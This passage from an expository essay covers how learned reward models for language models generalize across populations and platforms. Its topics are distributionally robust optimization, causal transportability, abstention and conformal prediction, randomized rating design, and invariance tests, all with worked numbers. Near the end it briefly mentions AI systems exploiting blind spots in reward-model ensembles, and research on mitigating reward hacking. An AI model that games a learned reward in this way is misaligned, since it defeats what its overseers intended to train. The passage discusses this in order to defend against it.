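They use two distances. The first, *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how far P changes the frequencies of examples. If 60% of raters prefer the first reply in every pair, a radius of 0.081 is just enough to include a population in which only 40% do. Within the same radius, a type of conversation can grow from 1% of the data to about 7%, but a type that never occurs in the data cannot be added, because that would make the divergence infinite.

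The second is the Wasserstein distance, which does allow new examples. In its simplest form, a radius of 0.1 covers a distribution that moves every example by 0.1, or one that moves one example in a hundred by 10. The guarantee therefore extends slightly beyond the data, as far as the radius permits. A developer must also decide how to measure the distance between two conversations.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of language models, the error in estimating the robust solution shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They also trained Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and report that both robust versions consistently beat ordinary DPO when the training and test objectives differed. A reward model generated the training preferences, so these experiments test a change between artificial objectives more than a change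 between people. *TPO* (2026) combines shifts in groups, prompts and preferences in one set and reports results at least competitive with earlier robust methods.

### Marking what differs

DRO covers every distribution in its set because it has no information about which differences are real. *Transportability* theory starts from that information. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) describes the differences between two populations with a *selection diagram*, a causal graph that marks each variable whose equation or noise may differ. Leaving a variable unmarked asserts that its mechanism is the same in both populations. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) defines a quantity as *transportable* if every model that fits both the diagram and the available data gives it the same value.

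*Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) explains how to check this on the graph for the effect of a treatment on an outcome. The analyst deletes all arrows into the treatment, then checks whether the measured variables block every path from the marks to the outcome. If they do, the effect within each combination of those variables' values carries over.

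Suppose an experiment finds that adding citations raises approval by 20 percentage points among experts and 2 points among other people. Half of the raters are experts, so the average effect is 11 points. If the new platform differs only in that 10% of its users are experts, the effect there is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points. The developer can calculate this from the share of experts among the new users, without collecting any of their ratings.

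A difference in the weight on politeness requires some new ratings. In a graph where accuracy and politeness both point directly to the judgement, the mark would go on the judgement, and then the whole rule would be in doubt. The developer has to split the judgement into parts:

accuracy → mark for substance → judgement

politeness → mark for manner → judgement

Only the mark for manner may differ between countries. The rule is then

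judgement = f(accuracy) + k · politeness + noise

where f is the same everywhere and k is not. The developer learns f from the old countries, collects some ratings in the new one, subtracts f(accuracy) from each, and fits k to what is left. If politeness and the noise both have variance 1, then 100 ratings determine k to within about 0.1, and the rule's expected error is 1.01. In the corresponding example with candor and a new weight of −1, IRM's error was 2.00 and ordinary training's was 3.56.

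We can check f with the same 100 ratings. If people in the new country cared only half as much about accuracy, the remainders would still depend on accuracy, and 100 ratings would usually be enough to show it. But the graph can't justify the split. If politeness changes how accurate a reply seems, the two marks are not separate and f does not transfer.

*PrefPalette* (2025) comes close to this design. It uses a set of attributes to predict which of two comments an online community preferred, and compares the average weight of each attribute across communities. It reports that its attribute-based predictions held up better on later data than those of competing methods.

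Sometimes the diagram and the data don't determine the answer, and more data from the old populations can't remove this uncertainty. For these cases, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) computes the largest error that any model consistent with the diagram and the data allows. One of its examples also shows that a diagram can justify more than the causal rule. The table gives the error rates of three classifiers in a simulated problem.

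| Features used | Source 1 | Source 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| causes and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| one effect of the outcome | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The third classifier works because the mechanism that produces the effect is the same everywhere. In the running example, a developer could likewise use warmth if people on all platforms expressed satisfaction the same way.

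Jalaldoust and Bareinboim apply related ideas to an imaginary set of panels that answer moral questions. People with the same moral outlook answer a question the same way on every panel, but the mix of outlooks varies:

P(answer | question) = sum over outlooks of P(outlook | question) · P(answer | question, outlook)

Suppose people are asked whether to test a risky drug on a volunteer, and 80% of those who judge by outcomes approve, compared with 20% of those who judge by rules. A panel where 70% judge by outcomes will approve 62% of the time, and one where 30% do will approve 38% of the time. If a model is trained on the first panel, its data contain only the overall 62% approval rate, which would also arise if both types approved 62% of the time. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim therefore search for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error over all the explanations that fit the data.

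Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested their method on images but not on moral questions. It scored 76.0% on the reversed Colored MNIST, where 14 other methods scored about 10%, but on PACS it did slightly worse than ordinary training (84.6% against 85.5%). Its guarantee requires that examples from the old domains have suitable counterparts in the new one. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim acknowledge that nobody can check this without data from the new domain.

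### Asking where the data leave the answer open

A reward model doesn't have to score every reply. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes a strategy with a very strong guarantee. Let V be the set of candidate rules that agree with every judgement so far. For a new case x:

- if all rules in V give the same answer for x, give that answer
- otherwise, abstain and ask a person

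If the true rule is among the candidates and people apply it without error, the true rule always stays in V, so this strategy never makes a mistake. The argument doesn't depend on where x comes from, so the guarantee holds under any covariate shift. It fails if people in the new setting judge by a different rule.

Functions f and g from the first table, which scored accuracy and warmth, disagree about an accurate reply that gets a cold message in response. Under the strategy, the learner would ask about the first such conversation it met. If f and g were the only candidates, one answer would show which was correct.

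The strategy avoids errors by asking questions, and how many it needs depends on where the replies come from. Suppose a rater approves every reply whose accuracy exceeds some unknown cut-off, and has so far rejected replies scoring up to 55 and accepted replies scoring 60 or more. The strategy asks only about replies that score between 55 and 60. After 999 ratings, the chance that the next reply from the same source falls in the gap is at most 2 in 1,000. On a new platform where every reply falls in the gap, the strategy may have to ask often at first, but it still makes no errors.

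Exceptions require many more questions. Suppose that keeping a secret is normally right, and any of 1,000 kinds of situation could be an exception independently of the others. Answers about 999 of them do not settle the last one, so the strategy must ask about all of them. The size of the largest such collection is called the *star number*. Abstentions become rare in the long run under every distribution only if this number is finite. So the dispute about whether anyone can finish the list of moral exceptions is also a dispute about how often a cautious system would have to ask.

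Real ratings contain errors, so usually no rule agrees with all of them. A common alternative is to answer only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold λ. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) shows how to choose λ from held-out data so that

P(answer is right, given confidence of at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

This allows for errors but requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) observes that most work on abstention makes this assumption and neglects covariate shift.

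Developers can also train several reward models and ask people when the models disagree. *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports that such ensembles are more robust under distribution shift but still have blind spots that a system can exploit. Five models trained in the same way may all have learned g, so their agreement is no evidence about f.

Questions to human raters matter most when they concern situations the system is likely to reach. *UBP2* (2026) collects judgements on pairs of simulated runs where both the predicted reward and the model's uncertainty are high, and reports faster learning than its baselines on most tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead lowers the reward where human annotations vary, although its annotations were hand-crafted. Variation between people also differs from a lack of data, because raters may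 disagree on a question that the dataset covers thoroughly, and asking more of them won't resolve the disagreement.

### Making the assumptions true

A developer who controls data collection can make some assumptions hold by design. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard random allocation of prompts and replies across a representative population as the gold standard. In the earlier example of medical specialists, random allocation would lower the detailed reply's share of choices from 75% to 40%, even if the developer didn't know who the specialists were.

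The right figure depends on what it is used for. If specialists keep writing most of the questions about rare diseases, 75% is the better forecast of what the people asking will prefer. A developer who allocates prompts at random and records each rater's expertise can calculate either figure, and can recalculate if the mix of users changes. With random allocation, though, raters judge strangers' questions and may care less about the answers than the people who asked.

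A developer can separate the effects of accuracy and politeness on raters' choices by writing four versions of each reply, one for each combination of accurate or inaccurate and polite or impolite, and showing each rater a random pair. Covering every combination of ten such features would take 1,024 versions, but a balanced set of 12 is enough to estimate all ten weights if the features' effects simply add up. Testing that assumption requires extra versions.

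Similar edits can show which features a trained reward model uses. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) changed the core cultural concept in 100 examples for each of three cultures but kept the explicit cultural label. Better reward models responded to the concept, while weaker ones relied more on surface wording.

Developers can also create environments, for example by randomly assigning raters to work with or without time pressure. Because assignment is random, any systematic difference in the ratings comes from the condition and not from which raters were assigned to it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking whether raters increasingly prefer validating replies as they see more of the material, but it presents this as a hypothesis and has no results yet.

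Training the raters is a more intrusive option. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to choose between simulated routes using one of two formulas, then asked for their choices in a different simulated world. The training had a statistically significant effect there for only one formula. Even when training works, it makes people's choices easier to model by changing how they choose, which is risky if the aim is to learn what they already value.

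### Testing for invariance

ICP tests whether one rule fits all environments. A developer who wants to know which part of the rule varies can fit

judgement = (w + δₑ) · features + noise

where w holds the shared weights and δₑ holds the departures from them in environment e. If a departure is too large to be chance, the corresponding weight is not invariant.

*PLURAL* (2026) uses a simpler regression with one term per country. In its human evaluation, people preferred its culturally trained model to the original with probability 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil. A single term per country can detect a difference in overall preference like this, but detecting whether people weigh a particular feature differently requires a term for each feature in each country.

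Such tests can easily miss small differences. With the politeness example's variances and 100 ratings per country, a difference of 0.8 between two weights would be obvious, but the usual 5% test would detect a difference of 0.1 only about 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,570 ratings per country.

People's own judgements also vary from one occasion to the next. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. That is the rate expected if each person has a favorite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 68%). Two countries with identical values could therefore disagree on about a third of comparisons. A developer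 should compare disagreement between groups with disagreement within them before concluding that values differ.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested generalization over time by comparing a model trained on all years with one trained only on data up to a cut-off, scoring both on later examples. At predicting what the press would pick up, the first model scored 0.734 and the second 0.668, with an uncertainty interval for the gap of 0.005 to 0.106. The second model was out of date, but it also had less training data, which may explain part of the gap.

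Passing all these tests gives evidence only about the environments they include. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) treats each survey as a measure of one population's preferences on one topic at one moment, and does not assume that those preferences carry over to other surveys.

A statistical guarantee about unseen environments is possible if the tested ones are a random sample of those the model will meet. If a share p of all environments violate invariance, and the test always detects a violation, then n environments will all pass with probability

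(1 − p)ⁿ

After 20 platforms have passed, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of platforms violate invariance. Lowering that figure to 1% requires 299 platforms to pass. These bounds don't cover next year's platforms, which can't be sampled today, or the new environment created by training a language model on the learned score.
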